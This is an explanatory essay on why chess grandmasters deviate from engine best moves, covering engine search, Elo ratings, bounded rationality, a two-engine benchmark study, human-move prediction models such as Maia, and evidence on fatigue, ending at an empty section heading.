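# Why chess players depart from the engine's best move, and when it pays

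## What does it mean to depart from the engine's best move?

A chess engine is a program that searches the possible continuations of a game and scores the resulting positions. The strongest engines now play far better than any human, so anyone with the record of a game can run each position through one and compare the player's move with the engine's first choice. If the two differ, the player's move is a departure. Economists and psychologists collect departures to learn how people decide when a problem is too complex to calculate fully. Tournament chess provides many such decisions, made by experts who badly want to get them right.

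Some departures from the engine's best move lose games. *WCC 2026 Round 5* (2026), a report by the free chess server Lichess, describes one from the fifth game of the 2026 world championship match. The champion, Gukesh D, mistakenly moved his queen to d2 on move 31, which gave the challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, an endgame he went on to win. Other departures give up an advantage too small for a human opponent to notice. Understanding either kind requires knowing what a best move is and how far an engine can be trusted to find it.

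### A best move that nobody can compute

Chess involves no luck once the players have drawn for colours, and both players see the whole board. The engineer Claude Shannon pointed out in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that every position therefore falls into one of three classes: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. So every position in which the game is still going has at least one best move, meaning a move that keeps the best result the position allows.

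In principle, a player could find a best move by listing every possible game to its end and working backward from the results. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and 40 such pairs give 10¹²⁰ variations. Shannon estimated that a machine trying one variation every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Faster hardware hardly helps. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter note in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) that an engine on an ordinary personal computer examines 10 to 100 million positions a second, at most a hundred times the pace of Shannon's imaginary machine. Chess was still unsolved in September 2026, when Dornbusch, in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »* (2026), reported Musk's prediction that it would be fully solved.

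In the last stage of the game, though, "best move" has an exact meaning, because a tablebase lists every position with only a few pieces left and records whether it is won, drawn or lost. Programmers build one by finding every checkmate among those positions and working backward one move at a time until they know the result of each position. Tablebases now cover practically every position with seven or fewer pieces, kings included, so a researcher can compare human play in these positions with perfect play. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, describe 2016 work in which Anderson and colleagues did this. Anderson and colleagues had to keep to positions with five pieces or fewer, which leaves out nearly everything that makes chess hard.

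### Why chess became a test case for bounded rationality

The rational agent of classical economics picks the option with the highest expected value. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who won the Nobel prize for his work on decisions, thought this described people poorly. His prize lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), lists what the classical model demands: knowledge of all the alternatives, the ability to compute what follows from each, certainty about how to value the consequences, and one consistent scale for comparing them. Simon used the term "bounded rationality" for the rational behaviour open to people who cannot meet those demands. The term now covers a family of theories, some about how people decide and some about how they should (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bounded Rationality*).

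In ordinary life, people tend to fall short of all the demands at once. Simon's first example came from Milwaukee in the 1930s, where two officials quarrelled over whether to spend money on maintaining playgrounds or on supervising the children in them. According to Simon's textbooks, they should have balanced the marginal return on each, but nobody could measure those returns and the officials disagreed about what a playground was for. In chess, the rules fix the options, everyone agrees on the goal, and nothing on the board is hidden. The remaining difficulty is computing the consequences of each move, so when a grandmaster misses the best move, the reason is not a lack of information about the position.

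According to Simon, people choose by satisficing. They look at options one after another and take the first that reaches an aspiration level, a standard of what is good enough. With experience, this level rises where good options are plentiful and falls where they are scarce. A satisficing chess player would look at a handful of moves and play the first that, say, keeps a small advantage, without checking whether a better one exists. Simon counted chess among the skills in which psychologists had found that people generally search a tiny, carefully selected part of the possibilities and stop at a satisfactory solution.

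A satisficer may leave a better move unplayed without being irrational, because looking for it takes time and effort. The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the difficulty this poses for standard theory with a bet on a remote digit of π. Under that theory, the bettor must act on everything that follows logically from what they know, and so must compute the digit even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether a theory could allow for the time and effort of thinking, and suspected, but could not prove, that the attempt would end in paradox. Simon raised the more practical objection that a person deciding whether to search further must estimate both the effort involved and the likely return, which adds a second calculation to a problem that was already too hard.

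The game theorist Robert Aumann ended his survey *Rationality and Bounded Rationality* (1995) with the open problem of finding "a meaningful formal definition of rationality" for situations where calculation takes effort or is limited. Strittmatter and colleagues, who quote him, regard the lack of such a definition as the main obstacle to studying bounded rationality, because it leaves researchers with no agreed standard for judging what people do. They see chess engines as a way round this obstacle, because an engine is a fully specified procedure for choosing with limited computation.

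### How an engine chooses a move

An engine cannot search to the end of the game, so it searches to a certain depth and estimates from there. It starts from the position on the board and generates the legal moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on. These form a tree in which each branch is a sequence of moves. Depth is the length of the branches, counted in single turns by either side. At the end of each branch, the engine applies an evaluation function, a formula that turns the position into a number, positive if White stands better and negative if Black does.

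Shannon gave a simple formula as an illustration. It counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracts half a point for each weak pawn (doubled, backward or isolated), and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The score is White's total minus Black's. If White has an extra knight and Black has two extra pawns, White leads by 1 on material. If Black also has ten more legal moves, the score falls to zero, meaning the position is level. The formula makes sense only in quiet positions. Halfway through an exchange of queens, one side is a queen ahead, and the score is meaningless until the other side recaptures.

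With scores at the tips, the program works backward. Shannon's small example has three moves for White and three replies to each, nine final positions in all. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so each White move is worth the minimum of its three. The minima are +1, −7 and −6, and White should play the move worth +1. In symbols, if f(i, j) is the score after White's move i and Black's reply j, the position is worth

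max over i of [ min over j of f(i, j) ].

In deeper trees, the engine keeps alternating between maximum and minimum, a procedure game theorists call backward induction. Engines save work with alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot change the final choice. If White already has a move scored at +1 and the engine finds a Black reply that limits another move to −7, it can reject that other move without scoring Black's remaining replies.

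Both chess studies named so far used Stockfish, a free, open-source engine. Version 8, in the 2020 study, scored the positions at the end of each line it searched with a handwritten formula covering material, king safety, mobility and pawn structure. Version 14, in the 2022 study, used a neural network that its developers had trained on a large database of positions with known scores. Both versions give scores in pawn units, where one unit is roughly the advantage of an extra pawn. A score of −1.00 means that Black has an advantage worth about one pawn.

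Backward induction is exact, but it starts from estimates of positions the program has not searched any further. A line that looks good at depth 21 may fail at depth 25. Engines also use rules of thumb to cut off many lines that look unpromising, and occasionally one of those lines contains the best move. The engine's choice is proven only when the search reaches a final result, such as a forced checkmate, a forced repetition that draws the game, or a tablebase position. Otherwise it is a very good estimate. Sunde and colleagues say that the engine's move may not be the best possible, but that on average it is better than any a human could find.

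Each generation of engines has reversed some of the previous generation's evaluations. AlphaZero, a program from Google, had defeated Stockfish by 2018, and Stockfish 14 is about 200 rating points stronger than the version that lost. Every engine will rate a move that loses a queen for nothing as bad, but a preference of a tenth of a pawn may well change with a new version or a few more seconds of search.

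### Ratings and clocks

Those rating points belong to the Elo system, which the Hungarian-born Arpad Elo devised to compare players by their results. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the loser had the higher rating. What matters is the difference between two ratings. A player's expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½, is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

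where D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. Equal players expect ½, and a player rated 200 points below the opponent expects about 0.24. A rating of 2,500 is one of the requirements for the title of grandmaster, and it is also the lower limit for the players in both Stockfish studies.

Sunde and colleagues put Stockfish 14 at about 3,544 and Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, at 2,856. By the Elo formula, Carlsen would score about 2 points in 100 games against it. The gap was smaller in the 2020 study by Strittmatter and colleagues. To save computing time, they limited Stockfish 8 to a depth of 21, which they estimate lowered its rating to about 3,150. Carlsen, rated 2,872 in that study, would score about 17 points in 100 games against it. (Engines get their ratings mostly by playing one another, so comparisons with humans are rough.) The 2022 study by Sunde and colleagues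 also limited its engine, to depth 24, so the version that scored the moves was presumably somewhat weaker than 3,544. Both engines are still very strong, but when the one in the 2020 study narrowly disagreed with a player of Carlsen's class, the player will sometimes have been right.

Chess players also have to manage their time. Each has a clock that runs only while that player is to move, and a player whose clock runs out normally loses. In a classical game, the slow form that most of the research is based on, a common allowance is 90 minutes each, with 30 seconds more for every move played and another half hour after move 40. That gives each player two and a half hours over 60 moves. Rapid games allow more than 10 minutes and less than an hour each, and blitz games 10 minutes or less. Digital clocks record decision time, which is how long a player chose to spend on a move, and remaining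 time, which is how long the player has left. Running short of time can undo hours of good play. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 9* (2026) reports that in game nine of the 2026 title match, both players had almost run out of time, and Sindarov, with a win in sight, blundered on move 32. They agreed a draw nine moves later.

### Scoring a move

The simplest measure is whether the player chose the engine's first choice. Strittmatter and colleagues count any of several top moves as a match if the engine scores them equally. They also leave out each player's first fifteen moves, because professionals memorise their openings and recalling a move involves little decision-making. A match rate is easy to understand and does not depend on the scale of the engine's scores. But a slip of a hundredth of a pawn and the loss of a queen both count as one miss. The match rate also depends on the evaluation gap,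 the difference in score between the best move and the second best. Almost everyone will match the engine when the opponent has just taken a queen and the only sensible move is to take back. But if five quiet moves score within a few hundredths of a pawn of one another, a strong player may miss the first choice most of the time without playing any worse.

A finer measure is the loss in pawn units, meaning the score after the engine's move minus the score after the player's, both from the player's side. Strittmatter and colleagues work through a position with Black to play. The engine's move, a knight to b4, leaves White ahead by 0.95. Black instead captured on b2 with the queen, which left White ahead by 1.14. Black's loss was therefore 1.14 − 0.95 = 0.19, or about a fifth of a pawn.

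Pawn units have their own drawbacks. A loss of 0.19 pawns matters in a balanced game but hardly at all when the player is already a queen behind, and a few enormous blunders can dominate an average. The 2020 study scored only the six best moves in each position directly. For any other move, it compared the engine's evaluations before and after the move. Those evaluations come from separate searches, the second starting one turn later, so part of a small difference may come from the search rather than the player's move.

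A pawn's advantage matters more in a level position than in a lopsided one, so analysts can convert scores into winning chances, usually with an S-shaped curve that is steep near equality and flat at the extremes. One illustrative curve is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.37s)), where s is White's advantage in pawns and the result is White's expected score. On this curve, Black's capture on b2 raises White's expected score from 58.7 to 60.4 per cent, a loss of 1.7 percentage points for Black. If White's advantage had instead risen from 9.00 to 9.19, Black would have lost only 0.2 percentage points. The curve's weakness is that it reflects the results of a particular population of players. An advantage that wins for a grandmaster with an hour left may be of little use to a beginner in a blitz game, and two positions with the same score can differ greatly in how hard they are to play.

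If somebody solved chess, none of these numbers would exist. With perfect play on both sides, a position is a win, a draw or a loss, and a move either preserves that result or worsens it. Shannon pointed out that for players of unlimited intellect the smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one. The engine cannot determine whether the queen's capture in the example changed the result. If the position was a draw after the knight move and is still a draw after the capture, Black lost nothing. If the capture turned a draw into a forced loss, Black lost half a point, and "a fifth of a pawn" badly understates the damage.

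All the measures share two further limits. First, they are calculated as if the opponent will find the best reply, but real opponents make mistakes, and make them more often in some positions than in others. A move's practical value is the result it can be expected to earn against a fallible opponent, and a move with a slightly lower engine score may have a higher practical value. Second, the measures don't account for the clock. Someone who plays a move worth 0.05 less after ten seconds, and saves five minutes for a crisis later, gets the same mark as someone who spends those five minutes on the same move.

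### Error, shortcut or saving

Even when the measurement is sound and a grandmaster really has played a weaker move, researchers disagree about what that shows. The disagreement began long before anyone analysed chess games in bulk.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky founded the heuristics and biases tradition. They gave people problems with a correct answer and studied how their answers went wrong. In one problem, 85 per cent of a city's taxis are green and 15 per cent blue, and a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time says that the taxi in an accident was blue. Most people put the chance that it was blue at 80 per cent. The correct figure is 12/29, about 41 per cent, because blue taxis are so rare that many reports of one are mistaken. People rely on the witness and forget the base rate, a heuristic, or mental shortcut, that leads most of them wrong in the same direction.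 Applied to chess, this view implies that a departure from the engine's best move is an error, and that departures will lower the quality of play and follow a pattern. One possible cause of such a pattern is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, by a factor of about two in the studies that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews. If loss aversion affects chess moves, players who are ahead and players who are behind should depart from the engine's choice in different ways.

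Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues accept that people use shortcuts but deny that this makes them irrational. Their "fast and frugal heuristics" are definite procedures with rules for searching, stopping and deciding. To judge which of two cities is larger, for example, one can start with the most reliable clue, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league, and decide by the first clue that separates the two. On small samples, such rules have predicted new cases better than linear regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together, because ignoring most of the data reduces the risk of mistaking noise for a pattern. Critics reply that the user must already know which clues are reliable, and that learning this takes a lot of work. This objection has less force for chess professionals, who have already done that work through years of practice. Research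 on expert intuition by Gary Klein, and later by Klein together with Kahneman himself, also holds that experienced people can often act well in complex, stressful situations without comparing the alternatives. If this is true of chess, strong players' quick choices should hold up well, and some of their departures should be better than what a calculating machine of the same strength would play.

Resource rationality, a name associated with Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, holds that the best way to decide is the one that does best once the time and effort of thinking are counted. The economist Kenneth Arrow had made the same point, that boundedly rational procedures are fully optimal once the computation they require is taken into account. On this view, a departure is sensible because the player stopped looking when another minute on the move was worth less than a minute kept for later.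 The theory predicts that players will think longest where thinking is most likely to change the result, that they will hurry as their remaining time shrinks, and that most of their departures will do little harm to their position. A long think over two nearly equal moves would count against the theory, unless the player couldn't have known beforehand that they were nearly equal. This exception is a weakness, because a theorist with enough freedom to decide what a player could have known, and how heavily to weigh the effort, can make almost any move come out as optimal.

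Comparing players' moves with a strong engine's choices cannot by itself show which of these views is right. Hardly any human move can score above the engine's first choice, so almost every departure counts as a tie or a loss, and the data will seem to support the view that departures are errors, whatever the players were doing. The value of a shortcut can be judged only by comparison with a player of similar strength, so Strittmatter and colleagues added a second engine, limited to a shallow search so that it plays about as well as the grandmasters.

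## How can an engine stand in for a player of limited powers?

Strittmatter and colleagues ran Stockfish 8 to depth 21 as their strong engine and to depth 12 as their equal-strength engine. They estimate that the equal-strength engine plays about as well as a human rated 2,700. They took each position from a real game and had the strong engine score both the grandmaster's move and the move the equal-strength engine chose there. The next position also came from the human game, so the equal-strength engine never played a game of its own.

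The arithmetic is short. Let b be the strong engine's score for its own first choice, h its score for the human's move and e its score for the equal-strength engine's move, all from the side of the player to move. The human gives up b − h, and the equal-strength engine gives up b − e. The difference is

(b − e) − (b − h) = h − e.

A positive result means the human chose a better move than the weaker engine, a negative result means the human chose a worse one, and zero means the human did not deviate from the weaker engine's choice. The score of the best move cancels out, but the method still needs the strong engine to determine which move is better when the two differ.

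Whether a grandmaster's departure from the strong engine's first choice counts as better or worse depends on which move the equal-strength engine picks. Suppose White is to move, and the strong engine's first choice, a rook move, scores +0.60. The grandmaster plays a bishop move that scores +0.50, a tenth of a pawn less. If the equal-strength engine picks a pawn move that scores +0.35, the bishop move is a better deviation (0.50 − 0.35 = +0.15). If it picks the rook move, the bishop move is a worse deviation (0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10). If it picks a knight move that also scores +0.50, there is no benchmark deviation.

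Strittmatter and colleagues derived the figure of 2,700 from their own data by comparing the engine's move quality with that of players at each rating level, using only positions where the human had more than an hour left. "Equal strength" therefore means equal average move quality when the human has plenty of time.

Most of their results are based on the number of benchmark deviations and ignore the size, which depends on the pawn scale. When they use sizes, they shrink the large ones with the formula sgn(d) · ln(|d| + 1), where d is the difference in pawn units and sgn(d) is its sign. A difference of nine pawns then counts about 24 times as much as a difference of a tenth of a pawn, instead of 90 times as much. Counting deviations and using their sizes give conflicting results for players who are behind.

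### The games and the base rates

The moves come from 1,982 classical games played between 2014 and 2017 in 97 round-robin tournaments, in which every player meets every other. The event at Wijk aan Zee supplied nearly a quarter of the games, and national championships about 30 per cent. All the players were rated at least 2,500, and their average rating was about 2,680. Excluding each player's first fifteen moves leaves 106,391 moves, or about 27 per player per game.

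The main regressions compare each move only with the same player's other moves in the same game. Each player in each game gets a separate constant, which absorbs everything that stays the same from the first move to the last. If a player rated 2,850 beats the depth-12 engine more often than a player rated 2,520 does, this raises the stronger player's constant but does not affect the comparison between that player's 20th and 35th moves. The constant also absorbs the effect of a bad night's sleep or a feared opponent, as long as the effect lasts the whole game. The estimates therefore rest on what changes from move to move, such as the clock, the score and the difficulty of the position.

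In 60.2 per cent of positions, the grandmaster's move and the equal-strength engine's move get the same score. The other 39.8 per cent are benchmark deviations. The grandmaster's move is better in 17.5 per cent of all positions and worse in 22.3 per cent, so when the scores differ, the grandmaster has the better move 44 per cent of the time.

Strittmatter and colleagues suggest that better deviations reflect human intuition and experience. The overall rate of such deviations cannot support this by itself, because any two players of equal strength who make their mistakes in different positions will beat each other's moves about equally often. If two programs each err independently in 30 per cent of positions, and lose the same amount with each error, the first scores higher in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 per cent of positions, the second scores higher in another 21 per cent, and they tie in 58 per cent.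 These figures are close to the real ones, though neither program has any intuition. Even a single engine can choose different moves when it searches to different depths. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) found that Stockfish did so in 31 per cent of positions between depths 11 and 15. The useful evidence is how the rates of better and worse deviations change with circumstances.

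### Weak points of the design

A better deviation can occur only where the equal-strength engine erred, because if its move is already the strong engine's first choice, the human can at best match it. Anything that makes the engine err more often therefore gives the human more chances to find a better move. Suppose a grandmaster finds a better move in half of the positions where the engine errs. If the engine errs in 10 per cent of simple positions and 40 per cent of complex ones, better deviations rise from 5 to 20 per cent, even though the grandmaster still improves on only half of the engine's errors. Worse deviations can occur only where the human erred. The rate of better deviations minus the rate of worse ones is easier to interpret, since it rises only when the human gains on the engine, but a rise could mean either that the human played better or that the engine played worse.

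A grandmaster and an engine can also play different moves and still count as agreeing, if the moves have equal scores. The strong engine scored about 17,600 of the positions, one in six, at exactly 0.00, presumably because best play leads to a repetition of moves. Several moves may keep that score. Strittmatter and colleagues repeated their analysis without these positions and report a similar pattern, but their tables only partly support this. The estimates for better minus worse deviations hardly change. However, the effect of being ahead on the rate of benchmark deviations drops from 8.0 to 2.2 percentage points, and being behind, which had made no clear difference, now lowers the rate by 5.2 points.

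A fixed search depth may also be a poor stand-in for human limits. An engine limited to depth 12 looks about six moves ahead for each side, whether the position is a quiet endgame or a wild attack. Strong players look at very few lines and follow some of them a long way. Strittmatter and colleagues fixed the depth so that deviations would show how humans adapt their thinking to the position. But a grandmaster may then deviate from the benchmark by using effort sensibly, calculating a critical line to the end and only glancing at a routine one. Even a program with limited computing power would do better to search less in easy positions and more in hard ones.

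*On the Causes and Consequences of Deviations from Rational Behavior* (Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter, 2020), the first version of the study, called the depth-12 engine a "rational benchmark" and likened an engine to a fully rational agent. The later version calls the same depth-12 engine a benchmark of "cognitively bounded rationality". The second name is fairer, but a deviation from the engine's move is not automatically a bias under either name.

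There is also direct evidence that limiting an engine's search depth doesn't make it play like a human. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested Stockfish at every depth from 1 to 15 on games between Lichess players rated 1,100 to 1,900. The engines matched 33 to 41 per cent of the human moves. Every version predicted strong players better than weak ones, and the deepest was the best predictor at almost every level. If a shallow search resembled weak human play, the shallow versions should have predicted the weak players best. Depths 11, 13 and 15 did almost equally well despite large differences in playing strength. The humans were amateurs playing online, and grandmasters in slow games may resemble the engine more. Still, the result shows that two equally strong players can choose quite different moves.

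The last weak point is an assumption that nobody can test. The study's real target is the move that a player would have chosen by calculating as well as limited powers allow. Call the strong engine's score for this ideal move i. The researchers want to know how often h differs from i, but they can observe only how often h differs from e. They assume that the two probabilities are equal in all circumstances:

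P(h ≠ e | X) = P(h ≠ i | X),

where X stands for the factors under study, such as remaining time or the number of moves played. Strittmatter and colleagues call the assumption natural in their setting and acknowledge that it is "fundamentally not testable", because the ideal move never appears in the data.

Most of their conclusions need only a weaker assumption, that the gap between the two probabilities does not vary with X. They study how the rate of benchmark deviations changes with X, so a constant gap would cancel out. But if the depth-12 engine played middlegames like a player rated 2,800 and endgames like one rated 2,400, grandmasters would seem to improve as the game went on, even if their play stayed the same. Comparing moves within one player's game would not remove this bias, because the engine's strength changes within the game too.

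### Other ratings and another engine

To test whether their results depended on how closely the engine matched the players in strength, Strittmatter and colleagues repeated the analysis on three other samples, with the engine still at depth 12. One included everyone rated above 2,000, which raised the number of moves to 196,736. The others covered players rated 2,400 to 2,600 and 2,600 to 2,800. In all three, every estimate of the difference between better and worse deviations kept its sign, and most stayed close to their original size.

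This is good evidence that the results do not depend on an exact match in strength. It is weaker evidence that fixed-depth search is a good model of human thought. If the model is poor, it is probably poor for players at 2,450 and at 2,750 alike, and the same distortion would appear in every sample.

The measure responds to skill in the expected direction, but the effects are small. In a version of the analysis that also compares different players, those rated 100 points higher make better deviations about half a percentage point more often and worse ones one and a half points less often, other things equal. A much stronger player will still often play a move that scores below the engine's.

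The strong and equal-strength engines are both Stockfish 8 and share one evaluation formula, so the strong engine may favour the kind of move the equal-strength engine chooses. To check for this, Strittmatter and colleagues replaced the equal-strength engine with Komodo 9, which is known for a more strategic style, also at depth 12. Stockfish still scored the moves. The estimates for better minus worse deviations again keep their signs, although the one for complexity is no longer distinguishable from zero.

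The base rate of deviation depends heavily on the engine. The number of moves in one of the paper's tables implies that 28,974 of the 106,391 moves, or 27.2 per cent, are benchmark deviations from Komodo, against 39.8 per cent from Stockfish. The drop is puzzling, because Komodo has a different evaluation formula, and one would expect its moves, if anything, to tie with the human's less often when Stockfish scores both. The 40 per cent figure therefore describes how often these grandmasters deviate from one particular engine. The direction of the main effects is much more robust than the base rate.

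### Perfect play as a yardstick

Tablebases give the exact result of best play in positions with few pieces, which avoids the risk of engine error. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) uses them to count a move as a blunder only if it worsens that result. This definition requires no pawn scale and no assumption about human limits. Even the world's best players get a noticeable share of these positions wrong.

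Besides leaving out most of the game, this measure treats all moves that keep a draw as equal, even if one gives the opponent an easy task and another a difficult one. It also compares people with perfect play, which no human can beat, and the second engine was meant to solve that problem. A researcher could get round it by using a tablebase to score both the human's move and a shallow engine's. The scores would be beyond dispute, but the doubts about the shallow engine would remain.

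### Engines trained to predict human moves

A more direct way to represent a human player is to train a program on human games. McIlroy-Young and colleagues did this with Maia, which uses the same kind of neural network as AlphaZero but learns to predict the move a person played. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million Lichess games from one rating band between 1,100 and 1,900. Maia assigns a probability to each legal move without searching ahead, and adding a small search made its predictions worse. Each version predicts best for players near its own rating, unlike the depth-limited versions of Stockfish.

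Later programs improved on this. In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues introduced Maia-3, a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs and covers all levels. They trained it on online blitz games, leaving out moves played after either clock fell below 30 seconds. The program in *Otter* (2026) and Dziwniel and Lu's model in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) both take account of the clock and the earlier moves.

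Other researchers have tried the Maia programs on stronger players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) tests Maia-3 on games by highly rated Lichess players. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) tests the older Maia-2 on games by 16 elite players of the twentieth century, including Fischer, Karpov and Kasparov. The table gives the share of human moves each program predicted correctly.

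| Program | Moves to predict | Match rate | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depths 1 to 15 | Lichess, players rated 1,100–1,900 | 33–41% | McIlroy-Young and colleagues |
| Maia, nine versions | Lichess, players rated 1,100–1,900 | 46–53% | McIlroy-Young and colleagues |
| Maia-2 | Lichess blitz, 2022 | 52.0% | Monroe and colleagues |
| Maia-3 | Lichess blitz, 2022 | 57.1% | Monroe and colleagues |
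| Otter | Lichess rapid | 55.2% | *Otter* |
| Maia-3 | Lichess, all speeds, May 2026 | 55.5% | Dziwniel and Lu |
| Dziwniel and Lu's model | Lichess, all speeds, May 2026 | 56.8% | Dziwniel and Lu |
| Maia-3, smaller version | Lichess blitz and rapid, players rated 2,500–2,800 | 62–63% | Carlson |
| Maia-2 | Games by 16 elite players | 45.0% | Sogliuzzo and colleagues |

Match rates from different sets of positions are not strictly comparable. Carlson kept nearly all the opening moves, which are easier to predict, while Monroe and colleagues left out the first ten moves of each game. The games in the last row are the most similar to the grandmaster games of the two-engine study, and their match rate is the lowest of any Maia program. Maia-2's highest rating category is "over 2,000", and adjusting the program to each of the 16 players raised the average match rate by only half a point.

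No model can predict a player's moves with 100 per cent accuracy. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, point out that even the same player will not always choose the same move in the same position. Monroe and colleagues suspect that predictions for weak and average players are already close to the maximum possible accuracy, which they put at around 50 per cent. They expect much more room for improvement with strong players, who are more consistent but have subtler reasons for their moves.

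Carlson's results suggest that calculation is part of what is missing. Carlson took the 16 moves that Maia-3 ranked likeliest in each position and gave a second network Stockfish's scores for them. For players rated above 3,000 on Lichess, the match rate rose from 61.1 to 68.4 per cent, including a small gain from modelling each player's style. The engine scores helped most where Maia-3's top-ranked move failed for tactical reasons and the human had avoided it. Carlson concludes that experts recognise promising moves and then check them by calculation. The match rate hardly rose for players below 2,800, but this does not show that they calculate less, because for blitz games Carlson supplied engine scores only from 2,800 upwards. If Carlson is right about experts, a depth-12 engine and Maia each model only part of how a grandmaster chooses moves, since the engine lacks human pattern recognition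 and Maia does not calculate.

Even an excellent predictor would be the wrong benchmark for some questions, because a network trained on human games also learns the mistakes that players of a given rating share. If all grandmasters get careless when they are ahead, the network will predict careless moves, and comparing the grandmasters' moves with its predictions won't reveal the habit. A comparison with a depth-12 engine would reveal it, because the engine's play doesn't change in this way. A predictor's most likely move can also be better than typical play, because players blunder in many different ways but tend to agree on good moves. Dziwniel and Lu avoid this problem by drawing moves at random according to the predicted probabilities.

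The researchers also isolated the effect of time pressure by changing only the clock information given to the model and leaving the position alone. They took positions in which the player had less than 5 per cent of the starting time left. Humans blundered in 11.6 per cent of them, and the model, given the real clock, in 11.4 per cent. When the clock input was changed to show plenty of time, the model's blunder rate on the same positions fell to 9.0 per cent. Comparing different moves from one game can't isolate the clock's effect, because the position changes too. But the model was trained on online games, and over-the-board players may respond to time pressure differently.

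## Do fatigue and high stakes make players depart more?

The grandmaster games in the two-engine study lasted 3.3 hours on average, and the longest took more than eight. Players get tired over that time, which might make them depart more from the engine's choices. To test this, Strittmatter and colleagues used the number of moves a player had already made as a measure of fatigue. They estimated how the rate of benchmark deviations changes with each additional move, holding remaining time, the score and complexity constant.

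Grandmasters deviate less often from the move of an equal-strength engine as the game goes on. With each further move, the chance of a benchmark deviation falls by 0.19 percentage points. Nearly all of this comes from deviations that improve on the engine's move, which fall by 0.18 points, while worse deviations show no clear change. Between moves 20 and 40, the chance of a better deviation drops by 3.6 points, a large change for something that happens in 17.5 per cent of positions.

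Strittmatter and colleagues describe this result inconsistently. In presenting the main estimates, they say that the fall in deviations contradicts intuition about fatigue. Shortly afterwards they write that fatigue implies "more frequent deviations", and their conclusion lists fatigue among the factors that "induce" deviations. The abstract of the first version, by Zegners and colleagues, mentions deviations "related to" fatigue, which would be true whether deviations rose or fell. The estimates do support the claim that the players' moves get worse relative to the engine's as the game goes on.

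That conclusion holds up in the alternative versions of the analysis, but the change in the overall rate of deviation does not. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with brackets around figures that can't be distinguished from zero.

| Version of the analysis | Any deviation | Better | Worse | Better minus worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, per move | −0.19 | −0.18 | (−0.01) | −0.16 |
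| Komodo as the equal-strength engine, per move | −0.14 | −0.14 | (0.00) | −0.14 |
| Comparing different players and games too, per move | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.03 | −0.13 |
| Without positions scored exactly 0.00, per move | (−0.04) | −0.12 | +0.09 | −0.21 |
| Per hour of play | −4.5 | −3.6 | −0.9 | −2.7 |

Leaving out the positions scored exactly 0.00 makes the most difference. Without them, the overall rate of deviation hardly changes during the game, but better deviations become rarer and worse ones more common. This looks more like what tiredness should produce, although players still do not deviate more often. Dead-level positions, in which different moves often tie, are probably more frequent late in the game, so including them would lower the overall rate for reasons that have nothing to do with the player.

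In the last row, hours of play replace the move count. Each hour the two players together spend thinking lowers the rate of deviation by 4.5 points, again mostly through fewer better deviations, and lowers the rate of better minus worse deviations by 2.7 points. But this version also leaves out remaining time and only marks whether a player is within ten moves of the extra time at move 40. An hour of play takes roughly half an hour off each player's clock, and in the main analysis, having half an hour less lowers the rate of better minus worse deviations by 3.2 points. Having less time left, rather than fatigue, could therefore account for the whole 2.7-point drop.

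The average result of moves that deviate from the benchmark also worsens, by about a tenth of a pawn over 20 moves on the compressed scale, which shrinks large differences. This is weak evidence of fatigue, because scores tend to be more extreme near the end of a game, when one side may be winning easily, and the same slip can then lose more pawn units.

### Why the move number is a poor measure of fatigue

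A player is more tired at move 45 than at move 20, but other things have changed too, including the number of pieces on the board. If the equal-strength engine makes fewer errors in simpler positions, better deviations will become rarer even if the grandmaster isn't tired. Strittmatter and colleagues adjust for complexity, which they measure by the time the strong engine needs to reach depth 21. That adjustment helps only to the extent that this search time reflects how often a depth-12 search goes wrong.

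Players' remaining time also changes as the game goes on. When the analysis includes only the move count, players spend 4.6 seconds less on each move than on the one before. When it also includes remaining time, the score and complexity, the figure falls to 0.8 seconds, so these other factors explain most of the speed-up. Strittmatter and colleagues read the remaining 0.8 seconds as a sign of fatigue, but players would also speed up if their decisions were becoming more routine in ways the engine's search time does not capture.

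Errors at amateur level closely track time pressure. In *Indoor Air Quality and Strategic Decision Making*, Künn, Palacios and Pestel (2023) found that the share of moves that were serious errors in the German tournaments they studied peaked at move 40, the last move before players received extra time. Players are no less tired at move 41, so fatigue alone cannot explain the peak.

The way games end can also make errors seem to rise with the move number, even if players never tire. Suppose that players have the same small chance of blundering on every move, and that each game stops soon after the first blunder because the loser resigns. In every decisive game, the blunder will then come near the end, so an analysis that compares each move only with the same player's other moves in that game will find more errors at later moves. This could explain some of the rise in worse deviations when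 the level positions are left out. Comparing different games has the opposite problem, because only games in which neither player collapsed earlier reach move 60.

A better test would compare a player's moves when rested with the same player's moves when tired by something outside the game, such as an earlier game that day. Studies of the time of day and of air quality in the playing hall come closer to this design, though neither factor is quite the same as fatigue.

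### Morning and evening play

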